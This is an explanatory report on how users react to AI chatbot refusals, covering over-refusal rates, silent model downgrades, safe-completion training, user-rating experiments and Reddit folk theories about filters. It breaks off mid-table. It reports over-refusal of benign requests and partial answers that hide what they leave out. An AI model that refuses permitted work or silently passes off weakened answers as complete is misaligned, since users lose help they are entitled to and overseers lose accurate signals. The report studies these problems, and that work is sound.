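# How users adapt to AI refusals, and what their workarounds reveal

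## What a refusal is and how users can respond to it

A refusal is a response in which an AI chat system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude declines, openly or in effect, to do what the user asked. In a hard refusal, the system says that it will not help. In a soft refusal, it moves the conversation to another topic or to general advice, and a user in a hurry may not notice. Partial compliance falls between the two and gives the user general information without the details that someone could act on. People react differently to each of these, and their reactions partly determine whether a restriction prevents any harm. Their reactions can also show whether the restriction made sense.

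The wording of a reply doesn't reliably show whether it is a refusal, because a model may say it won't help and then answer anyway, or agree to help and then not do so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the 3,200 results by what the user received. They found that 77% were refusals, 17% completed the whole task and 4% completed part of it. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request and the user got an error message instead of a reply from the model.

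### Where refusals come from

Most of the refusals in that experiment came as text from the model itself. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and this behavior is stored in the model's parameters along with everything else it has learned. Trained refusal is more flexible than a list of banned topics. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to take account of the earlier conversation, so it may refuse a request that looks ordinary on its own but follows signs of distress or harmful intent. Refusals can also depend on the account, so two people can type the same words and get different answers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk.

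A second kind of refusal comes from filters that run beside the model. These are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the main model's inputs or outputs. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff build one by writing rules that separate permitted from restricted content, generating training examples from the rules, and training the classifier on those examples. A classifier can stop a request before the model starts answering or cut off an answer halfway. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that the checks also cover stored memory, files, search results and material from connected apps, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.

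The third source is safety routing, in which the system passes a sensitive message to a more cautious model in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI began testing this in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies to single messages, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. OpenAI sends emotional conversations to models it thinks will handle them better, whereas Anthropic's similar "fallback" sends flagged biology or hacking requests to less capable models, which are less useful to an attacker. In both cases the user still gets an answer, though it may not be the help they wanted.

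Users have little evidence of which of these mechanisms caused a refusal. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, 23% gave no reason, 70% cited harm, illegality or ethics, and only 6% mentioned the system's own rules. Even a stated reason describes the request and reveals little about the mechanism. The reasons given also vary widely by model. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. Software developers who connect to Claude directly can see somewhat more. Anthropic returns the same "refusal" label for a classifier's block and for the model's own refusal, but adds a field that names the classifier's category. Someone using an app built on Claude sees only what the app's maker chooses to pass on.

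Users are not always told when a model refuses or downgrades their request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model silently downgraded some requests related to advanced AI development, and users could learn of this only from a 319-page safety document. Researchers objected, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company apologised the same week and made the switch visible. Claude's own apps now show a notice when a request falls back to another model and label the answer with the model that wrote it. What users know therefore depends partly on design choices, which differ between providers.

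### Refusing because of rules and refusing because of limits

Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorted the refusals in public training datasets into two families. In the "should not" family, the model could do the task but refuses because complying would break the law, expose someone's private information, or violate a rule set by the company that built the app. In the "cannot" family, the model is unable to do what was asked, for example because it can't process audio or because the question rests on a false premise.

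A user's sensible next step depends on whether the model lacks information or is following a rule. If it lacks a file or a fact, the user can supply it. If a rule is in the way, more facts may help (a nurse can explain why a question about overdoses has come up), but they may also change nothing. The two kinds of refusal can look alike. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about images, uses a separate label for generic refusals, which don't clearly cite either missing evidence or safety. A user who is told only "I can't help with that" doesn't know whether to add information, argue or stop.

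### False positives and false negatives

A safeguard can fail by refusing a harmless or legitimate request, which is called a false positive or over-refusal. For example, a filter against biological weapons might block someone who asks what a blood test result means. This happened with Fable 5, which Anthropic deliberately launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic judged that the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it did not yet have a more precise filter. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. It still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin.

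A false negative is the opposite error, in which the system gives harmful help that it should have withheld. According to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, lawsuits in the United States allege that ChatGPT helped a teenager commit suicide, including by offering help with a suicide note. If the allegations are true, this was a false negative of the sort that safety routing is supposed to prevent.

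Estimates of how common either error is depend heavily on who decides what counts as harmful. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, models fully answered 17% of prompts, but that figure probably overstates the rate of false negatives. The researchers took their categories from an automated safety labeller, and one category, specialised advice, covers things like medical and legal questions. Models refused only 47% of those prompts, compared with 95% of the prompts about violent crime, and many people would say some of the advice was fine to give.

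*RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, including 12 that it classed as benign, with five attempts at each prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. In the same baseline condition, Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all prompts, including those outside the benign set, so its low rate does not prove better judgement. Twelve prompts is a small sample, but a 50-point gap between two models from the same company is hard to attribute to chance, and it means that a user's experience of over-refusal depends a great deal on which model answers.

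If a developer only moves the threshold, one kind of error becomes less common and the other more common. A better classifier or a better-trained model can reduce both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while also refusing fewer harmless ones. But some errors will remain, because people with different purposes can make the same request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of such requests. In one, a person asks for some classic jokes, either as a humorist putting together a light-hearted book or to use them against a particular group. The model can't tell which from the request, so it will sometimes be wrong however it responds.

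### What a refused user can do

A user can accept a refusal, perhaps because the reason seems fair or the alternative offered is good enough, or give up on the task while still wanting it done. They can rephrase the request honestly, by making it clearer or adding true context about why they are asking, or disguise it by hiding or misstating its purpose. They can also complain to the provider or in public, or ask a different model on another service.

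A workaround is anything on this list that gets the refused task done. Workarounds range from honest rephrasing to deception, and they include taking the task elsewhere. A jailbreak is a workaround meant to make a model produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. Providers recommend several of the milder options. On a help page for an earlier model, Anthropic suggested that users blocked by its filters reword the question, explain their legitimate purpose, send feedback or switch to an older Claude model with different safety measures. The company also runs verification programmes that relax some restrictions for security and biology professionals.

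Honest rephrasing and disguise differ in whether the added context is true, and the provider usually cannot check, for example, whether a student who says a question is for a class is telling the truth. This makes repeated attempts hard to interpret. Anthropic charges software customers for some refused requests even when the model has produced no output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic limits the charge to categories where it measures few false positives, which is a reasonable precaution, but customers whose harmless requests are mistakenly refused in those categories also pay.

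The standard terms for two of the options come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) as the basic responses of people whose organisation or supplier has got worse. In his account, loyalty affects which they choose. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) applies both terms to AI services and adds that exit can be difficult. Other models may be easy to find, but people who have built working habits around one model cannot necessarily transfer them to another.

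Providers can notice both exit and voice, because customers who leave stop paying and customers who complain explain what is wrong. The argument over Fable 5 was a fairly successful case of voice, since the critics got a visible notice within days, though the restriction itself stayed. A user who rewords a prompt until it works keeps using the service, keeps paying if they were already paying, and tells the provider nothing. Switching to another service is the one workaround that is also a form of exit, at least for that task.

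Anthropic asks users to report mistaken blocks and says the reports help it narrow its safeguards. Someone who has already got their answer by rewording has little reason to file one. The user's attempts may survive in the provider's chat logs, but somebody has to look for them and work out what they mean.

### Folk theories

How a person responds to a refusal depends a good deal on what they think caused it. Someone who blames a single alarming word will change that word, while someone who thinks the company disapproves of the whole subject may drop the subject or stop using the system. Researchers call such a belief a folk theory, meaning a user's informal explanation of how a system works, based on what the user can observe.

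Much of the groundwork comes from studies of Facebook's news feed, where an algorithm selects which of their friends' posts people see. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and showed them everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had displayed. Of these users, 62.5% had not known that the feed left anything out. Some had explained the gaps by assuming that a friend had stopped posting or closed their account, or that the friendship had never been close, as in the remark that gave the paper its title.

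Most of the participants who knew about the algorithm had worked it out by noticing that some friends turned up far more often than others. They acted on what they believed, for instance by ignoring certain people's posts to see fewer of them. In a follow-up two to six months after the study, 21 of the 30 people who responded said they had started trying to influence what they saw, through the settings or by changing how they interacted with friends.

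The group's 2016 paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, identified ten folk theories in interviews with 40 users. It also found that people formed theories quickly once the interface gave them visible hints about the automation, and made plans that depended on those theories. These plans could rest on a mistake, since folk theories pass from person to person and, as Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* noted, often diverge from the truth.

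The Facebook study had a small sample of forty people, and chatbots differ from news feeds. A refused user normally knows that something has gone wrong, while most of the Facebook users did not. The refused user can also test an explanation within seconds by sending another message. But this test is unreliable because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different attempts. A rewording that works may have worked by luck and left the user more confident in a wrong theory.

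### Three questions to ask of each case

A workaround may reduce safety by getting harmful help to someone the safeguard should have stopped, or it may only get a legitimate user the answer they should have had at the start. It may also move a person to a service with weaker protections, where a later and riskier request is less likely to be refused.

Trust is the second, and it can rise or fall when people discover a hidden restriction. One participant in the study by Eslami and colleagues stopped using Facebook afterwards because she felt it had lied to her. But 24 of the 30 who replied to the follow-up were at least as satisfied with their feed as before.

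How users respond to refusals can also serve as an oversight signal, meaning evidence from use that developers or outsiders can use to judge whether a safeguard is working as intended. If hundreds of people reword the same question about blood tests, the filter is probably too broad. But this evidence is distorted by a selection effect, because the people who are recorded differ from those who are not. Persistent users leave a record of many attempts and angry users leave complaints, while someone who gives up after one refusal leaves almost no evidence, whether they were a patient with a fair question or someone the safeguard was meant to stop.

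## Experiments on how people judge refusals

In three experiments published between 2024 and 2026, people rated different ways a model can decline a request. Short, unexplained refusals did badly in all three, but the results differ on how much changing the wording can improve ratings. People most liked responses that left information out without telling them, which is a problem in itself.

### Bare denials

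Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, asked people to rate four styles of denial: brief with no reason (the baseline), factual, opinionated, and diverting the user to something else. They compared the styles both for requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and for requests its policies ruled out.

People found the baseline style significantly more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

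A likely reason is that a bare denial gives the user no useful information. The low score for relevance fits this explanation, since the same one-line denial could follow any request. A diverting reply at least acknowledges the topic and offers a next step. The study is from 2024, but bare refusals were still common among the much newer models that Li and colleagues tested.

### Five strategies and two motives

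Wester and colleagues did not vary why the user was asking, though people might object to a refusal when the user is a student and approve of it when the user is a fraudster. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 20 requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose, like the one for classic jokes. The requests covered four areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Each came with a harmless motive and a harmful one, and at least five of six human checkers had to agree on which was which.

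The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots. They put two requests to each chatbot, one with a harmless motive that the researchers had assigned and one with a harmful motive, which gave 3,840 rated pairs of request and reply. GPT-4o had written every reply in advance, using one of five strategies:

- Direct refusal declines and adds nothing.
- Explanation-based refusal declines and gives a reason.
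- Redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives only general information and doesn't mention refusing.
- Full compliance answers the request.

For some participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests and refused the harmful ones, while for the others they did the reverse. Participants rated each reply immediately on seven-point scales, including satisfaction, frustration, ethical appropriateness and how transparent the chatbot seemed about what it would disclose. The table gives the average difference from full compliance, in points.

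| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.36 | −2.63 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.71 | −1.77 |
| Explanation-based refusal | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.45 | −1.10 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.62 | −0.94 |

A full answer scored 5.5 for satisfaction, partial compliance about 4.1, and a direct refusal about 2.1. Every way of withholding information lowered ratings compared with a full answer, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Zheng and colleagues describe this as cutting negative perceptions by over half. Explaining the refusal also helped, but far less than partial compliance, except on transparency.

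The assigned motive hardly affected ratings of ethical appropriateness, even though participants were told in the survey question to take it into account. It accounted for 0.04% of the variation in ratings, while the choice of strategy accounted for about 22%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people partly infer what a model should do from what it does.

There are also less interesting explanations for the result. Some of the requests were very mild, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. Refusing to explain vaccines looks silly even to someone playing an anti-vaccine speechwriter. Participants were also only playing a part, and the researchers could not confirm that they kept their assigned motive in mind. The result probably holds for ambiguous everyday requests, but it is weak evidence of how people judge refusals of plainly dangerous ones.

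People seem to have minded refusals somewhat less when they were supposed to have a harmful motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, but their statistical model includes the motive, the strategy, and whether the chatbot had refused the right request. The first two completely determine the third, so the model cannot separate their effects. Adding the published coefficients together recovers the average for each group. A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and about 3.0 when it was harmful. For partial compliance, the drops were about 1.6 and 1.3 points. In both groups, satisfaction was still much higher with partial compliance than with direct refusal.

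### What models do and what training rewards

Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on their full set of 45 ambiguous requests and on 440 others that look harmful but become harmless in context. The models used partial compliance less than the other ways of declining, even though people seem to prefer it. The GPT-4 models most often refused directly, while Claude most often redirected the user. Stating a motive changed the models' replies considerably, more than it had changed the human raters' judgments.

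These models are old now, but partial answers were also rare in Li and colleagues' more recent experiment. This suggests the pattern has lasted, although the prompts and categories were different.

Training may be part of the explanation. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's answers, so that high-scoring answers become more common. Zheng and colleagues scored all five kinds of reply with five published reward models and with GPT-4o, which was given a scoring guide. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusal strategies. When the motive was harmful, several of the six models ranked direct refusal first. But on requests that look harmful, two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

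Zheng and colleagues treat the gap between reward models and users as a fault in the reward models, which is only partly convincing. The partial replies were written under instructions to be "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and in most conversations a reward model should give such answers lower scores. Users' ratings alone would also make a poor training target. Participants liked full compliance best even when their assigned purpose was harmful, so training only on their ratings would produce a model that helped everybody, including people with harmful purposes.

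### Refusals for lack of knowledge

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can refuse or make something up. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how people rate these two responses. The refusals in this experiment were for lack of knowledge, not for safety. The results may not carry over to ethical refusals, especially as votes on real chatbot replies suggest that people dislike those more than technical ones.

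The 599 participants each read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that the researchers had prepared using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw nine true answers, nine false ones and no refusals. Two groups each saw two refusals, and two others each saw four, with the remaining replies split evenly between true and false answers. In each pair, one group was told only that the system was unable to answer. The other was also told why, either that the system had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply, and the accuracy of every answer, from 1 to 5.

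Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. This order held in all four groups that saw refusals, even though participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

The accuracy ratings suggest that people who preferred false answers to an honest refusal had some doubts about those answers but did not think they were wrong. The average rating was 3.5, and false answers scored about 0.8 lower than true ones. Since everyone saw equal numbers of each, false answers must have averaged about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. People were choosing between a doubtful answer and no answer, and many would take the doubtful answer if little depended on it.

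The result still matters for training, because if developers reward whatever people rate highly, a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know. Nahar and colleagues conclude that user dissatisfaction is not enough reason to make a system refuse less, which seems right.

Explanations helped only when refusals were rare. When two of 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People were still dissatisfied at 1.91, since the scale starts at 1. Across the whole session, the group that saw two explained refusals was slightly less satisfied on average than the group that saw none (3.21 against 3.38).

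Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that explanations cannot make up for refusing too often. The explanations may instead have become less effective through repetition. There were only two stock reasons, so people who saw four refusals read each reason twice, and a specific reason for each question might have worked better. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities, and the difference matters to developers considering longer explanations.

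Participants rated the accuracy of the remaining answers about the same in all five groups, so admitting ignorance did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. Refusals also did little harm to the system's general reputation. A final overall score covering competence, trust, usefulness and willingness to use the system again did not differ significantly between groups.

People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong desire for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity, were the exception. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, which left them more exposed to the errors that such refusals prevent.

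### OpenAI's move to safe-completions

By the time of this experiment, OpenAI had changed how it trains models to handle borderline requests. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. This works poorly for dual-use requests, where the answer could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, who might want to celebrate a holiday or build explosives.

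Judging the request also makes the outcome depend on the request's wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about fireworks that asked for the same information. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused outright to answer the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead. One reward model scores how far the answer keeps to the safety policy, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. The final reward is the product of the two:

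reward = helpfulness × safety

A complete set of dangerous instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model toward the overview. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as safe alternatives and clear reasons for declining.

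OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Previously, the model had to refuse requests that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. Refusal now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft, but not detailed guidance. If the user states an intention to cause harm, it should decline to give even general information.

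Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scoring rules, which give hard refusals the lowest mark, so almost any polite alternative would have scored higher.

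Their human evaluation avoids this problem. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% of the answers from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's answer more helpful in 30%.

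Mistakes also became less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The new training may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, but the controlled comparison showed a similar shift across the wider set of prompts.

The idea has since entered OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In the February edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some categories of instruction require "refusal or extra caution". In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) changed this to "refusal or safe completion".

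*Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of requests that seem harmful but have a harmless purpose, and tests whether models become more useful when the user explains after the first reply. The models gave more help when the user supplied a real clarification, but not when the user merely pushed back. This is encouraging for honest users, but dishonest users can also offer an explanation.

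### Does partial compliance hide the restriction?

A partial answer can mislead someone who takes it for a complete one. One of the harmless roles in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues was a science teacher looking for classroom experiments with household chemicals. If the model gives the teacher a vague reply that doesn't say which combinations are dangerous, the teacher may assume that it covers everything important, whereas a flat refusal would at least have led them to check a textbook.

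The ratings can't settle this objection because participants may not have noticed the omission. They rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons, even though partial compliance was the only strategy that by definition hid the refusal. They did notice that something was lacking, since they rated partial compliance 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer. But a direct refusal scored 4.2 points lower, so partial compliance seemed much closer to a full answer than to a refusal.

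Zheng and colleagues defend the approach partly by noting that people are similarly vague with each other out of politeness. That is true, but people usually understand a vague reply to a dinner invitation, and misreading one is less dangerous than misreading a vague answer about mixing chemicals.

Hiding the restriction also gives developers less information for oversight. Users who don't know the model held back have no reason to rephrase, complain or look elsewhere. Developers would see fairly satisfied users and few complaints, and could easily conclude that a badly drawn restriction was working well.

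An AI system can admit that it is withholding information without making its answer any worse. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) looks at a related problem, in which a system answers questions from company documents, only some of which the user is authorised to see. In its due diligence and compliance audit tests, a baseline system that silently left out the restricted documents always presented an incomplete answer as complete. Another baseline, which gave answers of the same quality but added a warning, never did. The baselines were built to behave in these ways, so the result is more of an illustration than a discovery.

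Anthropic has adopted a rule along these lines. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it says it wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best effort, but it may keep its reasons to itself. This is a sensible compromise, because a detailed explanation could help an attacker work out what to try next, while an honest user mainly needs to know that something is missing.

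OpenAI's safe-completions are also more open about what they withhold than the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested. In the published fireworks example, GPT-5 first says what it won't help with and why, then lists safer ways to proceed. Zheng and colleagues would probably classify this as redirection, which people liked only about as much as an explained refusal.

Partial compliance may have scored so well because people liked getting some useful information, or because they liked not being told no. If the first explanation is right, an honest note about the omission should reduce its appeal only slightly. If the second is right, the note could remove much of the benefit. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate the two explanations. A better test would show people the same partial answer with and without a sentence saying what it leaves out, but none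 of the three experiments did this. The reviewers in OpenAI's study preferred a model trained to be open about its limits, which favours the first explanation, but they were judging responses to other people's requests.

Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports giving partial answers but gives no good reason to disguise them. Not every user will prefer partial answers, since at least one person seeking mental health support preferred hard refusals.

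### Ratings and behaviour

All three experiments measured what people thought of refusals, but none recorded what people did next. In Zheng's and Nahar's experiments, the researchers prepared the replies in advance, so participants could not reword a request, argue, or try another service. Participants were also paid to finish, which removes the most common reason for giving up.

The closest these experiments come to measuring behaviour is a question about future use, and the results differ. Zheng and colleagues' participants rated their willingness to keep using the chatbot three points lower after a direct refusal than after a full answer. Nahar and colleagues asked about future use at the end of the session as part of an overall score, which refusals barely affected. The difference may come from the timing of the question or the type of refusal. Annoyance just after a refusal is weak evidence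 that a user will leave, and it doesn't show whether those who stay will accept the refusal or look for a way around it.

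## How users explain restrictions and the prompting tricks they share

Users whose requests are refused often go to Reddit, where they post the request, guess why it was blocked and advise each other on what to try next. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these discussions with companies' published rules. Several popular explanations are partly right, but users have little chance of finding out which parts are correct.

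### What companies publish and what users report

Gao and colleagues collected 51 policy and support pages in late 2024 from 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The policies for all 14 tools prohibited users from getting around restrictions, but only five clearly described how to appeal a mistaken restriction. Most of those appeals covered restricted accounts, not blocked requests.

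DreamStudio, an image generator, offered no appeal when its filter blurred a picture. Its FAQ suggested trying again with a different prompt. But DreamStudio also banned users from bypassing its restrictions, so users had to work out which rewordings counted as bypassing.

The researchers searched seven Reddit communities for words such as "censor", "filter" and "refuse". They checked the 5,185 resulting posts by hand and kept the 1,123 about moderation during creative work, such as writing fiction or making pictures. Three researchers then coded a random sample of 130 posts and the 3,839 comments below them. The table shows how many of the six tools discussed there received each complaint.

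| Complaint | Tools (of six) |
|---|---|
| The system ignores the creative context | 6 |
| It blocks harmless requests | 5 |
| It treats similar requests differently | 5 |
| It doesn't explain its decisions clearly | 5 |
| The published rules are unclear | 3 |
| Appeals don't work | 3 |

These figures don't show how common each complaint was. More than half of the comments came from the ChatGPT community, while Perplexity's contributed a single post, so a low count may only mean there was little to read.

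The complaint about context came from writers of horror, fantasy and romance, who felt that the tools treated violent scenes as plans for real violence. One Midjourney user couldn't make Halloween pictures because the prompts mentioned blood. But some users of three of the tools praised the restrictions, including one who was glad that OpenAI prevented people from making fake sexual images.

Users described many different responses to restrictions. One complained of having to redo a ChatGPT message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter, which used up their limited messages. Others asked the chatbot for an explanation, tried jailbreaks or appealed. OpenAI banned one person over image requests, and they waited five months to get the account back. A Midjourney user didn't contact support because it took too much time and effort. A former user of ChatGPT's image generator became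 so afraid of triggering warnings that they stopped trying out ideas and eventually stopped using the tool.

Gao and colleagues did not count how many people took each step, and Reddit would be a poor place to count those who gave up without posting about it.

### The users who do nothing

An earlier study came closer to these quieter users. In *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) recruited 107 people through a survey platform and asked them to review 30 days of their conversations. The participants submitted 511 disappointing answers and described how they had responded to each. After removing unsuitable entries, the researchers analysed 377 answers from 94 people. All 377 came from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

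Only 27 complaints, about 5%, were about refusals, but users rated their dissatisfaction with them at 6.4 out of 10, almost as high as for inaccurate answers (6.5). When ChatGPT misunderstood a request, people usually tried again with more detail, but after a refusal they often did nothing, and some ended the conversation.

Participants who said they knew little about language models seemed to have a harder time. Refusals made up 8.6% of their complaints, compared with 3.9% for more knowledgeable users, though these were only 13 and 11 cases. The less knowledgeable group was also more likely to do nothing after a disappointing answer of any kind (39% compared with 31%).

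Kim and colleagues counted ChatGPT's statements that it had no opinions or lacked recent information as refusals, so many of the 27 cases probably had nothing to do with safety. They also excluded conversations held for fun or to test the system, so their results are little evidence about people who deliberately push against safety rules. Judging from the results, though, ordinary users seem to fight refusals less hard than one would think from reading Reddit. Chat logs, which other researchers have searched for feedback, may contain signs of the quieter reactions.

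### "Certain words are forbidden"

Many of the Reddit users believed that image generators block any request containing a word from a secret list. A Midjourney user blamed the word "cutting" after failing to get a picture of a kitchen with a cutting board. A ChatGPT user thought "headshot" was forbidden because of its violent meaning, even in a request for a portrait.

None of the companies published such a list, so the evidence comes from users' trial and error. Gao and colleagues accept that some image generators blocked particular words. That is plausible, since a harmless phrase with one violent-sounding word is the kind of prompt a crude word filter would catch.

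But trial and error can easily mislead people, because image generators may also check the finished picture, which comes out differently each time. One user of Copilot's image generator asked for a wedding between two comic-book heroes and was blocked, then asked for the same scene with a different couple and got it. With only one attempt per couple, the user couldn't tell whether the first couple's names were on a blocklist or the first picture happened to contain something the filter rejected.

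Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran a better test on text models in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asking several models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, and it refused 75 times. A fixed list of forbidden words would have produced the same result every time. At that refusal rate, a user who changed one word after a refusal on that page would have about a one in four chance of success even if the word made no difference, and might then recommend the change to others.

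Users are right that violent-sounding material can set off a filter whatever its purpose. Dai and colleagues ran the same Wikipedia pages through a separate moderation filter that OpenAI offers developers. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the content it flagged, including descriptions of television police dramas and a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. However, the filter is a trained classifier, so looking for a single word that triggered it may be a waste of time.

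A user who thinks the AI refuses requests because they contain banned words will look for synonyms, but explaining the purpose of the request might work better. In the study by Kim and colleagues, users rated the effectiveness of clarifying their request at 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.0 for repeating the prompt or making minimal changes to it. Those ratings cover all kinds of disappointing answers, so they are only weak evidence about refusals.

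### "They quietly tightened the rules"

When a familiar task stops working, users may suspect that the company has changed the rules without telling anyone, and some guess at the motive. In *Restrictions in AI Content Generation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user claimed that the company had removed the button for disputing a policy flag and speculated that it did so because so many people had complained.

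Individual users can't easily test this theory, because they rarely send exactly the same request months apart. To test it, Dai and colleagues built a system that sends the same Wikipedia pages to the models about every two weeks, so a change in the refusal rate can't come from a change in the request. They chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone makes a model unlikely to refuse over anything except the subject.

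Between July and September 2025, researchers found several increases in refusal rates that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because GPT-5's 20% came from just two newly refused pages and a model may refuse a page one day and repeat it another. The researchers therefore checked the abortion result by sending GPT-4.1 some of the pages 100 times each. It had not been refusing the main "Abortion" page earlier, but in this test it openly refused 88 times and avoided the task in some other way 12 times. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. Chance is unlikely to explain this, so the model or its safeguards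 very probably changed. The increase for the Israel pages is less certain because the researchers report no such check for them.

It is unknown why OpenAI would have made either change. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication in the same week that GPT-5's refusals rose. Dai and colleagues mention the bill as a possible reason but say they are speculating. A company-wide decision does not explain the Israel result well, because GPT-5 showed no similar increase.

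Overall, however, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, compared with 3.9% for the older GPT-4.1. Someone who thought in 2025 that OpenAI's models were refusing more and more would have been right about only a few topics.

These rates, however, include only explicit refusals. The researchers found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly seemed to cooperate while changing or leaving out part of the text. Some of the fall may therefore be a switch from hard refusals to soft ones, which would fit OpenAI's adoption of safe-completions. A user who wanted the whole text could still see that as tighter rules.

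### "The website is stricter than the developer interface"

Another theory is that the same model is more permissive through the API, the developer interface that lets other software send requests directly, than through the company's public website.

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 questions and statements on sensitive subjects such as religion, politics and sexuality. In one week of October 2025, the researchers sent each one to ChatGPT and Gemini through both routes. Two of the researchers then compared the paired replies and decided together which was more moderated, meaning more restricted or filtered. The AI models GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same comparisons. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge rated one side's reply as more moderated. Each judge rated the remaining pairs as no different.

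| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
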